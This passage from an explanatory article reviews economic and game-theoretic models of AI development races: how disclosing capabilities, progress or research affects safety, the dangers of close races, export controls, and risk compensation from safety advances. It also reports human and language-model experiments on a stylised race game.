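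Morris and colleagues also question the assumption of independent errors. Private signals may share a common error, such as a mistaken conventional wisdom, and one of the central bank's two sources may contain it as well. In their example with r = 1/2, where independent errors could never make extra precision harmful, the bank can publish its best estimate from both sources or use only the uncontaminated one. If the two sources are equally precise, the best estimate is more precise than the single source but leaves a larger average squared error (0.389, against 0.347), because it repeats a mistake that people are already making. Svensson considered it more sensible to assume that the common error in the bank's source is half as large, in which case the best estimate does better, with an average squared error of 0.20.

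In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) change the model to let the central bank influence the economy through policy actions as well as announcements. They report that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case.

### What determines whether public information helps

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, explain why such similar models give opposite advice. They study games in which choices may be strategic complements, where players want to do more of something when others do more of it, or strategic substitutes, where they want to do less. For each game, they compare how strongly players align their choices in equilibrium with how strongly they would need to align them to maximise average welfare.

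In Morris and Shin's model, people put weight on matching others, although matching has no social value. They coordinate too much, so public information can do harm. In a second model, each firm's return on investment rises with total investment. Each firm ignores the benefit that its investment brings to the rest, and the socially best degree of coordination is twice what firms choose. More precise public information therefore always raises welfare. Players in both models give public news more weight than its precision alone would justify, because it helps them predict one another. This overreaction is therefore not evidence that the news does harm.

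In Angeletos and Pavan's model, more information of either kind always helps when people coordinate to the right degree and the outcome would be efficient if everyone knew θ. The group then behaves like a single decision-maker who could always add noise to a better signal, so Blackwell's reasoning applies again.

Both public and private information can do harm if the outcome would be inefficient even with full knowledge. This can happen even when people don't care about one another's choices. Suppose that investing k above or below the normal level brings an investor θk, at a cost of k²/2, but that a share λ of the return comes at other people's expense. An investor who forecasts θ to be m chooses k = m. The expected gain to society is (1 − λ)m² − m²/2, or (1/2 − λ)m². Better information makes forecasts vary more with the true θ, so the average of m² rises. If λ is above 1/2, this lowers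 welfare, because the increase in investors' net gains is smaller than the increase in other people's losses.

Angeletos and Pavan show that in markets with many small firms, better shared information always raises expected total profits if the firms set prices, but may not if they set quantities. In their example, prices are strategic complements and quantities are strategic substitutes, so firms that set quantities would earn more if they all relied less on shared information.

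## Is it dangerous for racers to know each other's capabilities?

In the first AI race model, public information can be safer or more dangerous than private information. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following disaster risks for two teams with enmity e = 0.5.

| Range of capabilities, μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
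| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

If each team already knows its own capability, also revealing its rival's lowers the risk when μ is below about 1.67 and raises it when μ is above that.

### Two forces in the first model

When μ is small, no team reaches full safety in either condition, so the comparison depends on the winner's average safety. Under private information, the winner's safety is its capability divided by 1 + e. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 2μ/3, so average safety is 2μ/[3(1 + e)]. Under public information, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e. The lead averages μ/3, so average safety is μ/(3e). Public information is therefore safer whenever e is below 1. At μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, for example, average safety is 0.18 under private information and 0.27 under public information. This is because a laggard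 that can see the leader, and doesn't much mind losing to it, will not take a large risk to overtake it, while a team that cannot see its rival always has to allow for one close behind.

At μ = 4, most races are safe whether capabilities are private or public. Under private information, a race is dangerous only if both teams have a capability below 1.5, which happens 14 per cent of the time, and a third of those races end in disaster. Under public information, a race is dangerous when the teams' capabilities are less than 0.5 apart, which happens 23 per cent of the time, and about half of those races end in disaster. Two strong teams that would each take full precautions if neither knew the other's capability take fewer when they learn that they are close.

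The two risks are equal at μ = [(e + 1)² + e²]/(3e), for enmity up to about 0.62. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, which would put the crossing at 2.42 for e = 0.5. But at μ = 2 the risk is already higher with public information, at 23 per cent, than with private, at 19 per cent.) Public information is safer over a wider range of μ when enmity is lower. The crossing is at μ ≈ 4.1 for e = 0.1, and public information is never safer at e = 1.

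The effect also depends on enmity (e). At e = 0.5, letting teams see each other's capabilities lowers the risk by up to 15 percentage points at some values of μ and raises it by at most 7.5 points at others. At e = 1, it can only raise the risk, by up to 15 points. Someone who doesn't know μ would therefore have some reason to favour openness when enmity is moderate and secrecy when it is high, provided that the team with the highest capability minus precautions always wins.

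### Adding luck to the race

That proviso is what Emery-Xu and colleagues drop. In their two-state model, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, the state with the higher score (capability minus safety) is only more likely to win. If its score is higher by d, it wins with probability

1/[1 + exp(−md)],

where m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the 2013 one. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. The authors expect m to be low for a novel technology, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving on something that exists.

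They solve the game for the same three information conditions.

- *No information.* Both states choose s = μ/(2eq), up to a limit of 1. The new term q lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as luck becomes more important, because a small cut in safety then wins fewer extra races. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the disaster risk is zero up to m ≈ 4.8, then 5 per cent at m = 6, 11 per cent at m = 10 and 20 per cent in the limit.
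- *Private information.* Each state's safety rises with its own capability, as before. The risk is never lower than with no information, so a state's knowledge of its own strength makes the race no safer.
- *Public information.* Safety depends on the gap between the two states. There is one equilibrium for every m above zero, but it has no simple formula, so the authors compute it numerically.

More decisive races are more dangerous in the first two conditions, except where the risk is zero. For public information, the proof shows only that the risk is higher in the limit of a perfectly decisive race than in a pure lottery. In the paper's simulations, the risk rises sharply with m and then falls slightly above m = 20.

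The main result is that public information can be safer or more dangerous than private information, depending on m. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, it is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. This threshold is fairly high, since at m = 6 a state that drops all its precautions wins 99.8 per cent of the time against an equally capable and fully cautious rival.

But high decisiveness alone does not make openness dangerous. In the perfectly decisive race in the first row of the table above, public information is still safer. Even at the parameter values in the main figure, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49 per cent in both conditions, and a label in the August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues marks this equality. The extra danger from openness therefore appears above m = 6 and must fade again as m grows without limit. The threshold of 6 applies only to one pair of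 parameter values.

### Why luck makes openness safer

Luck raises risk by letting the weaker and less careful state win more often, but it also lowers risk by making cutting corners less rewarding, so states take more precautions.

The second effect is strongest in races where public information is dangerous. Suppose two states know they are equally capable and both choose safety s. If one lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so it gains mεes/4. It would have won half the races anyway, and each of those is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(em), capped at 1. With e = 0.9, safety is zero in a perfectly decisive race, but a little luck in the outcome raises it to 0.22 at m = 10, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.44 at m = 5.

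Making the race less decisive does much less for safety when the states' capabilities are far apart. If the gap is 0.5, the leader in a perfectly decisive race chooses safety 0.56 and always wins. At m = 6, the leader chooses 0.63, but the laggard chooses 0.29 and wins 28 per cent of the time, so the winner's average safety falls to 0.54.

Under private information, the stronger state usually has a clearly higher score, so a moderate fall in decisiveness (m) barely changes who wins. States then have little reason to adjust, and their precautions rise slowly. Under public information, a close race tends to end with nearly equal scores, so even a little luck can affect who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this difference to explain why, as decisiveness falls, races under public information become safer than races under private information.

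### When losers, enmity and regimes matter

When the loser's work can also cause a disaster, overall safety is γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. With no information, including the loser's safety in this way multiplies each state's safety by 1 − e(1 − γ), as long as no state is at the limit. At μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 10, weighting the winner and loser equally (γ = 0.5) raises the risk of disaster from 11 to 51 per cent.

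Under private information, weak states become more careful when enmity is somewhat below its maximum, because their safety now counts even if they lose. Moderately strong states are then the least careful, and they win more often than weak ones. For public information, the evidence comes from simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, in which the risk rises steadily with the loser's share.

Higher enmity does not make states more careful in any of the three conditions. It does the most damage when the race is decisive and the loser's safety also matters, because the risk is then near its maximum even at low enmity. Enmity can be high because the states are old rivals or because the technology would shift power between them. According to the paper, even bitter enemies would probably cut few corners in a race to build a new fighter jet.

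The model also allows states to differ in how much they mind a disaster, and assumes that democracies mind it more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The assumption about regimes comes from research on military casualties, not from evidence about technology races.

### Four historical cases

The paper compares the model with four episodes from the Cold War and after.

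| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race best fits the view that knowing a rival's capabilities intensifies a race. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that know they are far behind accept peaceful nuclear technology instead of trying to catch up.

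The missile race is harder to classify. American planners believed they were well behind and built quickly, but by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. If so, it would have worked by revealing Soviet weakness rather than the strength Khrushchev boasted of. In the August 2023 manuscript, however, Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and therefore proceeded slowly. Because the case is used to support the same cell of the table under both accounts, it is a weak test of the model. The four cases illustrate the model's logic, but nobody measured the disaster risk in any of them.

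Decisiveness is equally hard to observe, so the paper infers it from how confident people sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the governments believed that a bomb was feasible, and American spending had risen sharply. The paper uses this history to warn against exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress, because a state that overestimates m will cut corners for little gain.

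### What secrecy makes profitable

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other's speed, openness helps for a different reason. Both firms would like to advance no faster than the rising safety threshold. Each keeps to this pace because it expects its rival to race if the rival sees it go faster.

Now suppose a firm's internal models stay hidden for a time L, until it deploys them. A firm that has been pacing can then cheat.

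1. It switches secretly to full speed, which is 1, while its rival continues at the safe speed g.
2. For a time L the rival sees only models that the firm built while it was still pacing, so it doesn't react.
3. When the first of the faster models appears, the cheater is already ahead by L(1 − g).
4. The rival now races too. Both firms develop at the same top speed, so the lead never closes, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

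Punishment still comes, but too late to take back the lead. A longer lag makes the lead larger and the deviation more attractive.

In one of the paper's figures, a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α = 2, its rival's capability lowers it at rate β = 1, the discount rate is 3, and g is 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever deployed models are above the safety threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.400 to each firm, measured from the moment today's choices begin to affect profits and relative to profits at that moment. The value of cheating depends on the lag.

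| Lag, L | Lead when the rival finds out | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.410 |

Pacing is therefore stable up to a lag of about 0.61 and breaks down beyond it.

The lag makes no difference at either extreme of danger. If the effective hazard (roughly, the average danger of racing) is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms prefer a race to joint pacing, so openness will not restrain them. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag, because racing is too dangerous to benefit a firm even when hidden. In the example these limits are 0.5 and 1. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium outcome at every lag, so shortening the lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

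Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. For example, they could reveal it to an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as the AI testing group METR that follows a company's research from within. Their analysis assumes that both profits and danger begin at deployment, so hidden AI models cause harm only by giving their owner an advantage. If undeployed models can themselves cause a disaster, early disclosure might have further benefits that the analysis leaves out.

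In the 2013 model, two teams that are level and know each other's capabilities take no precautions. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also start level and know it, but this knowledge can support complete restraint because each firm can respond to what the other does next.

### Publishing every finding

Sharing research is a more drastic form of openness than revealing progress. Gan analyses an idealized version of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. All laboratories then work from the same frontier and reach each capability level together.

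In Gan's model, this removes both reasons for haste that come from rivalry. The first is the commercial prize. Extra research moves every laboratory forward by the same amount, so each has the same chance of winning whatever it does.

The second reason is that a laboratory slowing down alone bears the full loss from delay but removes only 1/N as much hazard as a general slowdown would. With a shared frontier, however, one laboratory's restraint delays everyone's arrival by only 1/N as much as a general slowdown, and it reduces the shared hazard in the same proportion. The laboratory therefore weighs the whole benefit of a month's delay against the whole loss, as the industry would if it set one speed for everyone.

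In Gan's illustrative scenario, a month of delay then has to reduce cumulative hazard by only 0.25 per cent to be worthwhile, compared with 8.3 per cent in the three-laboratory race.

| | Research share of computing power | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate frontiers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
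| All findings published at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row is the pace that the laboratories would choose jointly.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. Laboratories publish with a delay, which gives each a head start as long as the delay and restores part of the contest. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that research again. Finally, publications reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The only danger in the model is loss of control over AI, so it also omits the harm that outsiders might do with published methods.

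Partial sharing could make a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, sharing that made two teams equally capable would reduce both the leader's margin and its precautions to zero. Those teams could still win by cutting corners after sharing what they knew, which Gan's laboratories cannot do because whatever they find next also belongs to everyone.

### Four kinds of transparency

Advice for or against "transparency" can therefore refer to four different kinds of disclosure.

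| What rivals learn | Effect in the models | Policy it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels, before anyone chooses precautions | Safer than private information when luck matters or when μ and enmity are low; can be more dangerous in decisive races | Publishing test results, public demonstrations, intelligence on rivals |
| Current progress, during the race | Makes restraint easier to sustain at intermediate hazard | Embedded evaluators, early reporting of internal models |
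| Research findings | Slows laboratories to the joint pace if publication is complete and immediate | Open-source releases, rules on publishing research |
| Safety spending | Leaves the reward for speed in place | Safety audits, monitoring of computing power used for safety |

The last row is separate because racers don't learn about a rival's precautions under any of the information conditions in the first two models. Gan also treats monitoring of safety spending as a different policy from open source, because monitoring doesn't make any findings public. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, belongs mainly in this row. It provides for safety controls and outside audits but doesn't require the companies to publish the results, and in Gan's model it doesn't change the speed of the race.

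If a company publishes detailed test results for its internal models, rivals learn both whether it is keeping to an agreed pace and how close they are to overtaking it. In a decisive race, the information about compliance could support restraint, while the information about the gap could encourage corner-cutting. An embedded evaluator might avoid this conflict by reporting only whether the company has exceeded the agreed pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is all a rival needs to know to decide whether to keep to that pace too.

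## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

Under public information in the 2013 model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. A closer race is therefore more dangerous, unless the lead is still large enough for the leader to take full precautions. If enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent with a lead of 0.1, 40 per cent with a lead of 0.3, and zero with a lead of 0.5. Holding the laggard back can therefore only reduce the risk, and helping it catch up can only increase it.

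This conclusion depends on the assumption that only the first team to finish can cause a disaster. In the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the laggard never finishes first, so its carelessness never causes one. But a real laggard might deploy a dangerous system before it has caught up.

### A race in which each side can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), allows for this possibility. In its model, two states compete for the military or political advantage of being first to deploy a new technology successfully. The model is a stochastic game, which runs over many periods while chance moves the players from one situation to another. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which both states can see. At the end of each period, each state below level 3 has the same probability of moving up a level.

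In every period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology that it knows how to build.

- At level 1, it has only a basic version, which it understands poorly.
- At level 2, it can deploy the basic version more safely, or an advanced version that is more likely to win but as risky as the basic one was at level 1.
- At level 3, it can deploy without any risk of disaster or failure.

If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides who goes first. If nobody wins and no disaster occurs, the race continues. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses (where e is enmity), and 0 if it wins, so preferences are the same as in the 2013 model.

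In one of the paper's numerical examples, a risky deployment causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time and a safer one 1 per cent of the time. The example also varies "low-tech performance", the probability that deploying the basic version ends the race in victory or disaster. If this is 14 per cent, each attempt has the following chances.

| Deployment | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
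|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version at level 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Basic version at level 2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Advanced version at level 2 | 14% | 11% | 75% |

Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and do not randomise. When several exist, they take the one with the lowest disaster risk, so their results describe a best case.

### The laggard's decision

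Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Knowledge grows slowly in the example, with a 1 per cent chance of moving up each period, so the laggard cannot count on catching up soon.

1. If the laggard deploys, it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. When its attempt ends the race, the average cost to it is 11/14, or about 0.79.
2. If it waits, the leader deploys the safer basic version and usually wins. Waiting costs the laggard about 0.52 when enmity is 0.5 and about 0.88 when enmity is 0.9.
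3. The laggard therefore waits at an enmity of 0.5 and gambles at 0.9. The switch comes at about 0.79.

If the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy the basic version with a 1 per cent risk instead of 11 per cent. It then has an even chance of winning without the riskier deployment, and both states choose the safer one.

A weak laggard stays out even when enmity is high. If low-tech performance is only 11.5 per cent, the laggard's attempt wins 0.5 per cent of the time but causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time. When an attempt does end the race, the laggard loses 0.96 on average, more than it would lose by waiting. The probability that the whole race ends in disaster is then as follows.

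| Enmity | Low-tech performance | Laggard's choice while behind | Risk with a gap | Risk when level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14% | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 11.5% | Waits | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 14% | Gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

Catching up lowers the risk by 34 percentage points when the laggard is both hostile and capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up raises the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. The effect is small because progress is so slow that a state usually deploys the safer basic version before any state reaches level 3, whether or not the laggard has caught up.

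Faster progress makes the increase larger. In another of the paper's examples, each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up each period, enmity is 0.3, and a safer deployment has a 5 per cent risk. If a risky deployment has a 25 per cent risk, neither state deploys while one is ahead, because the leader will probably reach level 3 before the laggard catches up. Once they are tied, both deploy the basic version. Catching up then raises the disaster risk from 3.7 to 8.7 per cent.

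### The general conditions

Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern, in which the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance.

- If the product is at most twice the risk of a safer deployment, nobody deploys before level 3 and there is no disaster risk.
- Above that limit but below a second threshold, the laggard waits, and a level race is riskier than one with a gap.
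- Above the second threshold, the laggard gambles, and the gap is riskier.

The first limit comes from a level race in which both states wait. Each has an even chance of eventually winning, so its expected loss is e/2. Deploying the basic version would end the race with a probability equal to low-tech performance. This would reduce the expected loss by that probability times e/2, but it would also add to the risk of disaster. Waiting is at least as good as deploying if the reduction is no larger than the added risk.

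The proof requires that safer deployments carry little risk and that knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. The risk of a risky deployment must also be in a middle range: low enough for a desperate laggard to accept, but high enough that tied states avoid the advanced version. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the same pattern appears in numerical results for many other values.

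The main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when there are more than two states. With three states, a single leader is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. At values in between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. If even level 3 is dangerous, a large gap is riskier than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high.

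Most parameters, including the safety of the technology itself, can raise or lower the risk in this model, but higher enmity never lowers it.

### Export controls and help for a laggard

Stafford and colleagues wrote soon after the United States tightened its restrictions on semiconductor exports to China in 2022. In their model, whether such controls reduce risk depends on how hostile and capable the laggard is. If it is weak or only moderately hostile, keeping it behind is safer than helping it. If it is hostile and capable, controls that hold it just behind the leader prolong the most dangerous situation.

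There are two opposite ways to reduce the danger. Other countries could help the laggard catch up, which lowers the risk in the first example from 41 to 6.8 per cent, or they could widen the gap until the laggard gives up. Reducing low-tech performance from 14 to 11.5 per cent lowers the risk to 8.1 per cent. In the model this also makes the leader's basic version less effective, so it represents export controls only roughly. Either policy could backfire if it stops halfway. Help that turns a weak, hostile laggard into a capable one without bringing it level with the leader would raise the risk from about 8 to 41 per cent.

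Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing too far from their results. They suggest that reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying, may work better than managing the gap between them. They also note that theft of secrets could lower or raise the danger, since it can bring hostile rivals level or make an incapable laggard capable.

Bargaining changes which gap between rivals is best. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact, similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The shared knowledge preserves the laggard's ability to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, so the pact can work where a promise of payment would not be credible. When the rewards of leading are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is moderate, whereas in *Safety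 Not Guaranteed* a moderate gap can be the most dangerous kind.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they fall behind. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

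The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The data did not support a prediction, made before data collection, that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race either.

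The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50 to 57 per cent. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.048), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost no increase in the odds to an increase of about 80 per cent. If the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice, the increase falls to 27 per cent and is no longer statistically significant.

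Its sign also depends on what the players had just done, according to the coefficients in the same regression.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | +34% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | −16% |
| Both Unsafe | −19% |

Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so most decisions did not follow a round in which both players had chosen Safe. In the regression without these distinctions, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, so the paper's title overstates the result.

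A rival's last move was a much better predictor. When the two players were about level and the player had chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 80 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations can be read as a causal effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

The experiment cannot show whether a close race is safer overall. A setback harmed only the winner, so a laggard could not cause a shared disaster. The experiment also did not vary enmity or the laggard's capability. An experiment would have to vary both to test the reversal in Stafford and colleagues' model.

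### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models play the same game. In the two-player version, each of seven models played against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

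GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to that of human players, but its behaviour was different. All eleven of the study's common move patterns appeared among human players, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences of moves fitted none of them.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
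|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% Unsafe | 21.9% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% Unsafe | 84.0% Unsafe |

In both models, the rate rises when a fourth company is added and falls when a fifth is added. This is weak evidence about competition, because adding a company also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

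The effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. With no description of the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described the executive as willing to take large risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often than those in last place, at 63 per cent against 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because a company that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so is more likely to be in the lead. The same process may explain some of the negative figures in the human experiment, where winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

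It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. When tested, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The paper does not report the same test for the seven models in the two-player comparison. Races between language models can show how a given model responds to a given prompt, and they are a cheap way to try out an experiment's design before paying people to play. They are not evidence of how companies or governments would behave when they fall behind.

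## Do safety advances and limits on computing power reduce risk?

Better safety research and tighter limits on computing power are two common proposals for making an AI race less dangerous. Both also change how developers behave, and in some models that change adds more risk than the proposals directly remove.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an action has become safer. A driver who wears a seatbelt, for example, may drive a little faster and so lose part of the protection. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may have a similar effect. It makes models more reliable, so some companies may become comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

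Stafford and colleagues distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. If a government promised to pay for AI accidents, each release would be as dangerous as before, but taxpayers would bear the cost. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would remove the moral hazard, but risk compensation can still occur.

Total risk is roughly the risk of each deployment multiplied by how often developers deploy. Suppose a deployment causes a disaster 10 per cent of the time and developers deploy in 20 per cent of races. Total risk is then 2 per cent. If safety research halves the risk of each deployment to 5 per cent and developers respond by deploying in 30 per cent of races, total risk falls to 1.5 per cent. If they deploy in 50 per cent of races, it rises to 2.5 per cent. Halving the risk of each deployment therefore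 raises total risk if deployments more than double.

A person who acts alone and bears all the harm may also respond this strongly, but cannot end up worse off, because they could still behave as before and face less risk. In a race, each player also faces the extra risks that its rivals take, so everyone can end up worse off.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states choose between risky and safer deployments. The paper varies the chance that a risky deployment causes a disaster and keeps that chance at 5 per cent for a safer one. One state starts ahead, and each state again has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level each period. The paper's equilibria imply the following probabilities that the race ends in disaster.

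| Risk of one risky deployment | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, behaviour changes twice as the technology becomes safer.

1. When a risky deployment has more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, neither state deploys while one is ahead. If they draw level, both choose the safer deployment.
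2. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, level states switch to risky deployments. The leader no longer wants to wait for the laggard to catch up, so it makes a safer deployment straight away.
3. Below about 17 per cent, the laggard gambles on a risky deployment. The leader responds with a risky deployment of its own, because the more powerful version gets the first chance to win.

Reducing the chance that a risky deployment causes disaster from 25 to 16 per cent therefore raises the overall chance of disaster from 3.7 to 17.1 per cent. Both states are worse off. If disaster counts as a loss of 1, the leader's expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and the laggard's from 0.27 to 0.41.

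Once both states make risky deployments at every stage, safety improvements can't make them any less cautious, so any further improvement lowers the overall risk. More hostile states reach this point while the technology is still dangerous, with a risk of about 31 per cent for an enmity of 0.6. A safety advance that cuts the technology's risk from 25 to 16 per cent therefore lowers the overall risk for bitter rivals but raises it for moderate ones. In the table, the overall risk for moderate rivals never falls back to its original 3.7 per cent.

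These figures are again for the safest equilibrium. At 25 per cent and an enmity of 0.3, there is another equilibrium in which level states make risky deployments and the overall risk is about 10 per cent. States already in that equilibrium would gain slightly from a small safety improvement. The jump at 17 per cent would still occur, because the only equilibrium below that figure is the one with risky deployments throughout.

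Stafford and colleagues prove that risk can rise in this way when no state is ahead, as long as safer deployments carry little risk and the basic version's performance is in a middle range. For races with a leader, the evidence is numerical.

They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings are good enough to reduce risk substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial advance in safety could persuade governments to field them while substantial risks remain.

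They also suggest making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead. In the example with an enmity of 0.3 and a 19 per cent risk from risky deployments, reducing the risk of a safer deployment from 5 to 2 per cent leads states that are level in the race to choose it. The overall risk then falls from 9.6 to 3.2 per cent.

### When compensation is only partial

In a related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, developers choose from a continuous range of safety and performance. Readers can try the model in GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. After a safety breakthrough, companies can keep their performance at lower risk, or accept more risk for better performance. Competition pushes them towards performance, which can cancel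 the entire safety gain.

This doesn't happen if companies already operate at a performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't trade the extra safety for performance, so every safety improvement lowers risk. As in Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research helps most reliably when developers are already reckless.

Modeling Cooperation is more sceptical that total risk could rise. In this model, it can rise only if safety improves at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group considers the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

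Gan's calibrated race gives an idea of how large partial compensation might be. In the baseline, three laboratories use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety research and 50 per cent for capability research. Gan then raises every laboratory's safety share, or changes the safety yield, which is how much a month of safety research adds to safety knowledge. The table compares the catastrophe probability if the laboratories kept their research share at 50 per cent with the probability after they adjust it. (The 46 per cent figure is a calculation from Gan's formulas.)

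| Change from the baseline | Risk at 50% research | Research share chosen | Risk after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Safety share raised to 25% | 46% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Safety yield 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| Safety yield 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
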